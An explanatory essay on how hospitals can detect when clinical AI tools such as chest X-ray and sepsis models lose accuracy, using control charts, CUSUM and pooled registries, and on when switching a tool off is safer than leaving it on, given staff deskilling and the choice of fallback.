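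Catching milder faults sooner means accepting more false alarms. If a fault cut the count only to 185, a chart with its limit at 160 would take about nine months on average to catch it. Raising the limit to 173 shortens the wait to about six weeks, but a working tool then sets off a false alarm about once a year. The higher limit is a good choice for the X-ray tool, because a false alarm takes staff only a few hours to check, but it would be a bad choice for an insulin controller that shut off at every alarm.

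Weekly performance also varies more than chance alone would suggest, because flu seasons and holidays change who gets an X-ray. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a Covid-19 tool whose AUC stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. Staff therefore need to set the limits from their own past data, and the limits will usually be wider, and detection slower, than these calculations imply.

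Small hospitals need a chart that combines results from several weeks. A hospital might take 400 chest X-rays a week and confirm one lung cancer. Its tool normally flags 40 images a week, but a faulty version flags 30. If staff investigated only when a weekly count fell below 22, three standard deviations below normal, they would take about 19 weeks to notice the fault. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller shortfalls. Each week, staff subtract the count from 35, the midpoint between 40 and 30, and add the result to a running total that can't go below zero. They investigate when the total passes 18.

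| Week | Flags | Shortfall from 35 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 33 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 21 |

The chart signals an alarm in week 4, although no single week stood out. On average, it detects the fault in a little over four weeks, with about the same false alarm rate as the slower chart.

### Counting confirmed cancers

To show that the tool has become less accurate, the hospital has to compare its flags with confirmed diagnoses, and that takes much longer.

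Suppose staff will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm from a working tool and want an 80% chance of catching a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cancers they need is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Staff would check 50 confirmed cancers and raise the alarm if the tool had flagged 35 or fewer. A working tool would flag so few about 6% of the time, and the faulty one about 81% of the time.

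At five cancers a week, the group needs ten weeks to collect 50. It must then wait about four weeks for the label delay, the time between the tool's output and the confirmed diagnosis. The total is 14 weeks, which is how long the second X-ray group took to find its fault. About 70 patients with lung cancer have an X-ray in that time, and the tool misses about ten more of them than it should.

The hospital with one cancer a week needs 54 weeks to finish the test. By then, its tool would miss about eight extra cancers, nearly as many as the larger group's tool, because the test needs the same number of cancers in both places. But within a year the vendor could update the tool or engineers could change the scanners again, so the hospital may never finish testing one stable version.

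Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if staff start counting on the day the fault begins. If staff check consecutive batches of 50, a fault can start halfway through a batch, and one fault in five will get past the first full batch, delaying detection by another ten weeks. Over a year of five batches, a working tool has about a 27% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

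The calculation also assumes that doctors confirm every cancer within four weeks. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the patient may not come back for months. If radiologists overlook 30% of the cancers that the tool doesn't flag, the tool's sensitivity among promptly diagnosed patients seems to fall from 85% to 73%. This drop is smaller than the real one, and detecting it takes about 17 weeks instead of 14.

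Lee and colleagues call the label delay "ground truth lag", and conclude that oversight has to consist of repeated reassessments because continuous learning from outcomes isn't possible. Because of the delay, a hospital has to be willing to pause a tool when it raises fewer flags, without waiting for proof that it is unsafe, and use the later diagnoses to check whether the pause was right.

### When a correct warning prevents the event

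When clinicians can prevent the event a tool predicts, outcome data are misleading as well as slow to arrive. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 100 would deteriorate without intervention, and a tool warns about 80 of them. Clinicians respond and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations. Of the 60 patients who still deteriorate, 40 had a warning, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 67% when it is actually 80%. A hospital with a stop threshold of 70% would switch the tool off even though its warnings had helped protect 40 patients.

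Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the tool raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, even though the tool had not changed. The share of its alerts that seemed correct was off by about 65%.

The cleanest solution is to withhold the tool's output for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but once clinicians rely on the tool, this may deprive those patients of good care. Hospitals could instead monitor whether patients do better overall, but results may disappoint because clinicians ignore the alerts or no good treatment exists. A third option is to include treatment as a model input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse, since many models learn that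 treated patients are sicker and so give them higher risk scores.

They propose estimating how many events the tool prevented and adding them back to the total. In the ward example, 20 patients deteriorated without a warning. If the hospital estimates that treatment prevented 40 more deteriorations, the total is 100 and the sensitivity is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. To make that estimate, staff need to know how well the treatment works and how much more often patients get it because of the tool.

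This method works well in the simulations, but it relies on an estimate of the treatment's effect that nobody can fully verify, and it handles only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient. Epic's sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the method doesn't cover it yet. A simpler check is to track how often patients without an alert deteriorate. The tool doesn't change these patients' care, so successful treatment prompted by an alert can't distort the rate. However, a rise could mean either that the tool is missing more people or just that the patients are sicker.

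### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. No independent test attracted wide attention until 2021. For that test, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had paused the model's alerts in 2020, applied the model to nearly 40,000 earlier hospital stays. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for nearly one patient in five. Clinicians would have had to assess eight patients with alerts to find one case.

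Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom clinicians are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

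These results are for the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 the company released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four. Most alerts were still false, because at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

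Differences between hospitals matter at least as much. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

This study also has a labelling problem, because its definition of sepsis counts only patients who had cultures taken and received antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case it predicted, which makes the model look better than it is. The ward example had the opposite bias, so hospitals can't assume that the bias always runs in the same direction. Reassuringly, sepsis rates didn't change when the four systems switched versions.

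The way performance is measured can also determine whether a tool is switched off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted each patient's highest score, and 0.62 when it counted every prediction. A hospital with a minimum AUC of 0.70 would keep the tool under the first method and switch it off under the second, so stop thresholds need to specify the calculation as well as the number.

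Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Monitoring without confirmed diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses take so long that much recent research tries to detect unsafe performance without them. The MHRA tested this approach in its AI Airlock, a scheme where manufacturers try out products with the regulator. FAMOS, a monitoring platform from the company Newton's Tree, was one of the four products that completed the pilot. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow used the platform to monitor two commercial chest X-ray tools. Some of the paper's authors work for Newton's Tree.

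FAMOS flags images that look unusual, most of which in this trial had quality problems such as visible jewellery or poor positioning. It also runs a CUSUM chart on each tool's findings, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and tracks how often radiology staff agree with the tool.

The adjustment should reduce false alarms when younger patients arrive in flu season. But the charts were tuned to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive finding. The fault in the X-ray example lowers the share of flagged images from 10% to 7.5%, which cuts the odds by only 27%. A chart tuned to detect a halving would be very slow to pick up this fault.

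In Glasgow, readers agreed with the tools more often as the weeks passed, while agreement in Leeds stayed level. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) suggests that automation bias caused the rise, since the Glasgow readers were trainees who often worked at night or early in the morning. That is plausible, but each site had only four readers, and the MHRA accepts that one person could have caused the trend. Agreement could also have risen because readers learned that the tools were usually right. To check for automation bias, a hospital could include a few images on which it knows the tool is wrong and see whether readers object.

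The trial used stored X-rays, and nobody introduced a fault on purpose. It therefore shows that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring, but it gives little evidence of whether they would catch a loss of accuracy. The researchers also lost half their results on inputs and outputs, because the platform kept the raw data for 30 days and they tried to extract one site's data after that.

Another method has several other models examine the same image. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses this method to tell doctors how much confidence to place in each result from a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Unlike a chart, this could help the very first patient. But models trained on similar scans may share a weakness, so the scanner update could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

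Hospitals can also have a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports to serve as substitute labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that compares these labels with an imaging tool's output at several sites and lets local staff inspect disagreements. The labels are available as soon as the radiologist finishes the report, which removes the four-week delay. However, they aren't independent of the tool, because a radiologist who trusts it may write "normal" when it flags nothing.

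Small errors in the labels also matter a great deal when a disease is rare, a problem that *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) investigates. Suppose the first X-ray group's language model finds all five cancers in a week's 2,000 reports but wrongly labels 1% of the other patients as having cancer, which adds 20 false cases. A working X-ray tool flags four of the five real cancers and about two of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity is 6 out of 25, or 24%. The faulty tool would score about 19%. The real fall from 80% to 65% would appear as a fall of only five points, and both figures would be far too low. Having a radiologist check the 25 positive labels would fix most of this and take very little time.

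Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should use separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. This is sensible, because otherwise staff may switch off a tool that still works well on new patients. Dolin, Li and colleagues also want methods that need as few confirmed diagnoses as possible. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

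If no radiologist reads the image, the hospital loses a check that was part of routine work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the films that an autonomous tool calls normal. This would reveal a gross failure, but a smaller one could go undetected for years. If the first X-ray group let its tool clear 1,800 films a week alone, a working tool would miss an average of one cancer among them and the faulty tool 1.75. Radiologists who re-read 5% of the films would need about five years to tell the difference.

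### Tools that write text

Language models are harder to monitor than imaging tools, because there is no single correct version of a drafted note to check it against. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists several ways these models can get worse or go wrong, including outdated knowledge, invented text and the loss of earlier abilities after further training. It treats monitoring them as a subject for future research.

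The AI Airlock tested a safeguard in which a company called AutoMedica had its model look up official UK treatment guidelines for each medical question and answer from them. The model invented no information in 436 answers, while a model without the guidelines invented information 23 times. That is an improvement, but finding no inventions in 436 answers is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, a tool that answered 1,000 questions a week would give about seven invented answers, which staff would have to find among the other 993.

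No hospital can read every note, so a second language model could be used to check them. In a separate Airlock project on computer-written radiology reports, the MHRA found a risk of "circularity", in which one model repeats another's errors and biases instead of catching them. A hospital that uses an automatic checker should have clinicians grade a random sample of the same notes to measure how much the checker misses.

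### What hospitals check, and what people report

Most US hospitals say they do some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The shares of those users that evaluated their models were as follows.

| Type of check | Any models | All or most models |
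|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only 51% of those invited responded, and the published questions don't distinguish a weekly control chart from a yearly meeting. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, yet 18% of respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch. Monitoring that this person doesn't know about is unlikely to lead to a quick shutdown. Small, rural or independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI at all, and Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally.

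When monitoring fails, detection depends on somebody reporting the problem. The MHRA concludes that people often discover risks such as drift and automation bias only after harm, if at all. It says that people underuse both UK reporting channels, one for manufacturers and the other, the Yellow Card scheme, mainly for patients and staff. Underreporting also seems to affect the FDA's database, which holds adverse event reports for only a small share of AI devices.

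In August 2026 ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its reporting network to AI errors and near misses (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network is confidential and free. It accepts reports about AI tools that aren't medical devices, such as note-drafting software, which fills a gap in the official systems. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

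ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are. The 35% is the most useful figure, because people whose job is to find safety problems often couldn't tell whether they had seen one.

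More reports would help detect visible faults, such as an invented drug in a note, but not missed cancers that nobody connects with an X-ray tool.

### Pooling data across hospitals

Hospitals could detect rare failures much faster by pooling their results. Suppose 50 small hospitals each confirm one lung cancer a week, and all install the same scanner update, which lowers their AI tool's sensitivity. Each hospital alone would need 54 weeks to detect the fall, and by then the tool would have missed about 400 extra cancers across the 50 hospitals. With pooled results, they would have 50 confirmed cancers a week and could detect the fall after five weeks, when the tool would have missed about 38 extra cancers.

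The gain depends on how they combine the data. If only ten of the 50 hospitals install the update, average sensitivity falls only to 77%, and a test on the pooled total takes about 27 weeks to detect the drop. Comparing results by scanner software version would cut that to nine weeks. A registry also has to allow for differences between patients, or it will raise false alarms about hospitals whose patients are harder to assess. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first Epic model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

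Hospitals would have to share the number of confirmed cancers and how many of them the tool had flagged, broken down by scanner version. The AI manufacturer would have to report each change of model, and the scanner manufacturer each change of software. Patient records could stay where they are, as they already do in FAMOS, where each hospital processes its own images and shares only totals. Very small totals can still identify people, so a hospital with one cancer a week might have to report monthly, which would delay detection by a few weeks.

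As the MHRA describes FAMOS, a manufacturer sees trends for its own product at every site, a hospital sees all the products at its own site, and regulators see combined trends. Hospitals should also see how the same tool performs elsewhere. Central health records could extend this monitoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators or institutions could search South Korea's national insurance claims and safety data for signs of trouble without giving developers the raw data, though they warn that centralisation brings its own privacy risks.

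Someone would also have to decide how large a change should lead to action, and the MHRA found no clear method for setting those thresholds. A shared registry makes the question more pressing, because if its chart crosses a limit for one scanner version, the manufacturer, the regulator and perhaps ten hospitals will all see the same warning, and each may assume that another is dealing with it.

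## Whether switching off is safer than leaving the tool on

A hospital that knows a tool has become less accurate should still switch it off only if the fallback would do less harm than the faulty tool. It should judge the fallback by the care its current staff can deliver with the skills they have now, which may be much worse than the care the hospital gave before it bought the tool.

### One fault, two right answers

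Suppose that radiologists in the first X-ray group catch 90 of every 100 lung cancers when the tool works properly and 82 when it is faulty, and that they caught 84 before the group adopted it. If they can still catch 84 without it, switching the tool off means two fewer missed cancers in every 100, and the group should do so.

But suppose that after years of relying on the tool they catch only 79 unaided. Shutting it down would then mean three more missed cancers, so the group should leave it on while engineers look for a repair. A manager who relied on the old figure of 84 would wrongly shut the tool down, thinking that was the cautious choice.

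The group confirms about 260 cancers a year, too few to settle the question by comparing catch rates. To tell a catch rate of 79% from one of 82% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 2,700 cancers read with the tool and another 2,700 read without it. It therefore has to estimate how well its radiologists would do unaided.

Whether switching off is safer can also depend on how long the tool stays off, because people may relearn a skill by using it. Suppose the radiologists' catch rate climbs steadily from 79 to 84 over the first 20 weeks of unaided reading. They would do worse than with the faulty tool for 12 weeks and better after that, but the gains would not make up for the early losses until week 25. A two-month suspension would therefore do harm, even though retiring the tool permanently would eventually do good.

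Another option is to keep the flags on and warn the radiologists. The faulty tool flags 65 of the 100 cancers. The radiologists trust it too much and find only about half of the other 35, so they catch 82 in total. If a warning led them to find 70% of those 35, they would catch 89 or 90, nearly as many as with a working tool. The 70% figure is probably optimistic, since the unflagged cancers may be the hardest to see and the warning's effect may wear off within days. But a warning takes little time or money, and a group that doubts its fallback should consider it.

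### What the sum leaves out

Counting only the cancers caught leaves out the harm from false alarms. The faulty tool flags about 150 X-rays a week, and about 147 of those patients don't have cancer. If radiologists send one in ten of these 147 patients for a CT scan they would not otherwise have ordered, switching off the tool spares about 15 people the scan and some worry each week. That could justify a shutdown even if radiologists miss slightly more cancers without the tool.

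The added workload is a reason to leave the tool on. If unaided reading takes 30 seconds longer per image, reading 2,000 images a week takes nearly 17 extra hours. Radiologists might take that time from reading CT scans, and the delay could hurt patients who never had a chest X-ray. If the hospital used the tool's flags to order the reading queue, radiologists will also find some cancers later once it is switched off.

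The sum also counts all cancers equally. Missing a small tumour that a surgeon could have removed is much worse than missing an advanced one for a few weeks. If a fault makes the tool miss mainly small tumours, switching it off may therefore be justified even when the totals favour leaving it on.

### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

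Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterwards the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

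In the same study, the detection rate on days with AI, after its introduction, was 25.3%. As in the X-ray example, performance was worst in unaided work after the tool's introduction, better with the tool, and best in unaided work before it. A centre that judged a shutdown by its old unaided rate would expect to gain about 3 percentage points, while one that used its current unaided rate would expect to lose about 3. The Polish tool was not faulty, and the gap between 22.4% and 25.3% could be chance, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of baseline can matter.

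The same figure is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. Detection fell on both kinds of day, as it would have if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra patients may have differed in ways the study couldn't adjust for, and they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring.

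Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that using AI made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. If so, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using the tool has already made their unaided work worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of lost skill and treats the Budzyń study as an early signal. It notes that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, and that its results could reflect seasonal changes or a different mix of patients.

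A Norwegian trial has since tested the effect of removing the tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

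| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. The less experienced doctors' rate ended higher than it began, at 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end, five found more and two found about the same.

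This is better evidence than the Polish study for a permanent shutdown, but it doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also didn't help those doctors while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

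Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies, which share an author, Yuichi Mori. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade after the tool is removed. If so, a long shutdown would be less worrying. But the Norwegian figures are averages over the whole final phase, so they could hide a drop in the first few weeks, which matter most when a hospital switches off a tool overnight. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, although ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

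Some of the skills clinicians lose may not be worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more concerned, and says of clinicians there, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

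Chehade's example is a fair warning against preserving every old skill, but surgeons could let that skill decline because they had found another way to deal with the complications. A hospital can let unaided X-ray reading decline if it has a second, independent tool to fall back on, but not if its written fallback is unaided reading.

### What outages can show

Outages are useful evidence because nobody chooses when they happen. A hospital could compare patients treated while a tool was down with similar patients treated just before and after. The harm from an outage of the whole electronic record would greatly overstate the harm from losing one AI tool, because staff also lose access to test results, allergy records and drug orders.

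We can learn little about harm from the outages and pauses of AI tools described so far. When two imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic stopped running, nobody complained. Radiologists may have managed well without them, or they may have assumed the algorithms had found nothing. The published accounts of Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts do not report whether more patients deteriorated during it.

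*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults use less cannabis. The algorithm ran on the same machine as the software that delivered the app's messages, and the two competed for memory until both crashed, disrupting delivery. A fallback that shares a machine with the tool could fail with it, so a hospital that keeps its downtime instructions inside the record system should also print them.

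### Choosing a fallback

Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, recommends that a tool default to a safe mode that keeps humans in control when its performance degrades. This is a sensible starting point, but its safety depends on how much skill and time those people have, and a hospital often has other options.

| Fallback | Works best when | Main danger |
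|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Staff have kept the skill and have the time | Slow or less accurate care |
| Earlier version | An update to the tool caused the fault | The old version may not suit today's patients or equipment |
| Simple rule | Clinicians have tested the rule on real cases | Staff trust a bad answer as much as a good one |
| Partial restriction | The fault affects only some patients or machines | Staff lose track of where the tool is working |
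| Random choice | Every option is acceptable for the patient | Somebody uses it where the options are not equally safe |

Restricting the tool can be safer than leaving it fully on or switching it off. Suppose 40% of the X-ray group's images come from scanners without the update, where radiologists using the tool still catch 90% of cancers. If radiologists catch 84% unaided, they would catch about 86% overall with the tool limited to those scanners, compared with 85% if it stayed on everywhere. With the tool switched off everywhere, they would catch only 84%, because they would lose it on the scanners where it still helps.

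Falling back on a simple rule can be unsafe, even though the rule is easy to run and always gives an answer. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an experimental system that sorts patients' written symptoms in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, into critical, urgent and routine. An early build matched keywords when no AI model was available. In a test, the keyword matcher caught only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the critical cases it missed to the routine queue, with a confident message.

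Bayizere removed the matcher. The system now returns an error with an instruction for staff to triage the patient by hand, and adds nothing to the queue. This is safer because a nurse will examine a patient nobody has sorted, but may not recheck a patient the software has already marked as routine. If a model is running but its output for a case is uncertain, the system places that patient after the critical patients and before the urgent ones.

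The system has never handled a real patient, no clinician has checked its labels, and Bayizere can't reproduce the matcher's exact error rates because the test script was not saved. The case illustrates a bad fallback well, but it is weak evidence about keyword rules in general. Refusing to answer helps only if a nurse is there to do the triage.

Bayizere also built a safer kind of rule that can make a case more urgent but never less. A mistake by such a rule wastes staff time and may delay other patients, but it can't push a critical patient down the queue. Its list of trigger terms is still empty because no clinician has approved any.

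Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In its trial, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt. Data from the electric toothbrush sometimes arrived late or not at all, for instance because the user had docked it badly. Ghosh and colleagues explain that when the algorithm couldn't get the data it needed, the system chose at random among the available options, with equal probability. This was a reasonable fallback because an unneeded or missed prompt does almost no harm, and the trial could carry on collecting usable data. Choosing at random would be indefensible where a wrong choice could seriously harm the patient, such as between two doses of insulin.

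A hospital needs to record when any fallback was in use. In another trial, of the exercise app HeartSteps, the system filled in missing step counts with estimates and overwrote those estimates when the real counts arrived. The researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. A hospital reviewing past cases would have the same trouble if it couldn't tell which patients staff had treated with the tool and which without.

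### Finding out whether the fallback works

The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to assess their dependence on each AI tool before launch, every year after that, and whenever the tool's role changes materially. The assessment covers how critical the tool is to the work, how quickly something else could replace it, and whether staff have lost the skill or capacity to do the job by hand. Hospitals also estimate the effect of losing the tool for an hour, a day, three days and a week. If each unaided reading takes 30 seconds longer, the extra reading time for the X-ray group would be as follows.

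| Time without the tool | Images | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 286 | 2.4 hours |
| 72 hours | 857 | 7 hours |
| 1 week | 2,000 | 17 hours |

A radiologist can stay late to cover the first day, but nobody can do that every week for three months. A manufacturer can easily take that long to repair an AI model, so it would make sense to add a three-month line to the assessment.

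Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a written fallback without resources is not a safeguard. Human oversight counts only if the people are in post, can still do the work without the AI and practise it often enough. Shelby writes about British finance, but one of the examples also applies to clinical AI. A company whose AI assistant answers customers' questions can fall back on its call centre, but not after cutting the call centre's staff because the assistant is doing so well. Similarly, if the X-ray group saves 17 reading hours a week and then gives up half a radiologist's post, its written fallback will stay the same, but it will no longer have the staff to carry it out.

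The council's annual test can be a discussion around a table or a live drill, and staff have to demonstrate that they are competent. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows how to reorder the reading queue, but not that radiologists have become worse at finding small tumours. To test for that, the group could have ten radiologists each read 60 old X-rays unaided, half of them with known cancers, which gives 300 readings of cancers. A fall of ten percentage points since the previous year in the share of cancers they find would probably stand out, while a fall of five could be chance. People also look harder in a test, so their daily performance is probably somewhat worse.

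Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Switching the tool off on some days to keep staff in practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell, although the AI may not have caused the fall. Feedback might help more, such as showing radiologists afterwards which cancers they missed on the days without flags, but neither colonoscopy study tested this.

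If a test shows that the fallback is worse than a faulty tool would be, the hospital should say so in its shutdown plan. Until it has retrained or hired staff, it should also accept worse performance from the tool before shutting it down. The hospital may be uncomfortable writing that it will tolerate a worse tool because its staff can no longer manage without it, but keeping the stricter threshold would trigger a harmful shutdown.

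### When several tools fail together

A hospital usually plans for the loss of one tool at a time, but several tools may run on the same model. Suppose a clinic's 30 doctors use three products from different vendors, all built on one company's language model. If that model fails, each doctor needs an extra 45 minutes a day to write notes, 30 minutes to sort patients' messages and 15 minutes to write discharge summaries. The clinic could probably absorb any one of these, but together they take 45 hours of doctors' time a day, and all three fallback plans rely on the same doctors having spare time.

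Shared models also weaken some fallbacks that look independent. If the clinic plans to replace a lost note-drafting tool with a rival product, the plan fails when both use the same model. The council recommends that hospitals record which model each tool uses, require vendors of high-risk tools to list their components, and rehearse losing several tools at once. Shelby adds that a supplier can be critical to an organisation even if no single use of its model is critical.

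When several tools share a faulty model, the clinic doesn't always need to switch them all off. If the model has started inventing drug names, the clinic should stop the note-drafting tool and the discharge summaries first, because another doctor may act on an error in either. It could leave message sorting on for a day or two if staff can quickly check the order of the queue. This spreads out the extra work and leaves staff free for the most important fallbacks. If an attacker may have taken control of the model, the clinic should disconnect all three tools at once and cancel routine appointments to give staff time for the extra work.

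Shelby suggests building software that lets an organisation swap one company's model for another's. That would help when a supplier has an outage, but in medicine the replacement is effectively a new tool with its own errors. The clinic should test the replacement in advance on the clinic's own notes and messages, and repeat the test when either model changes. Otherwise, it may replace a fault it understands with an unfamiliar one.
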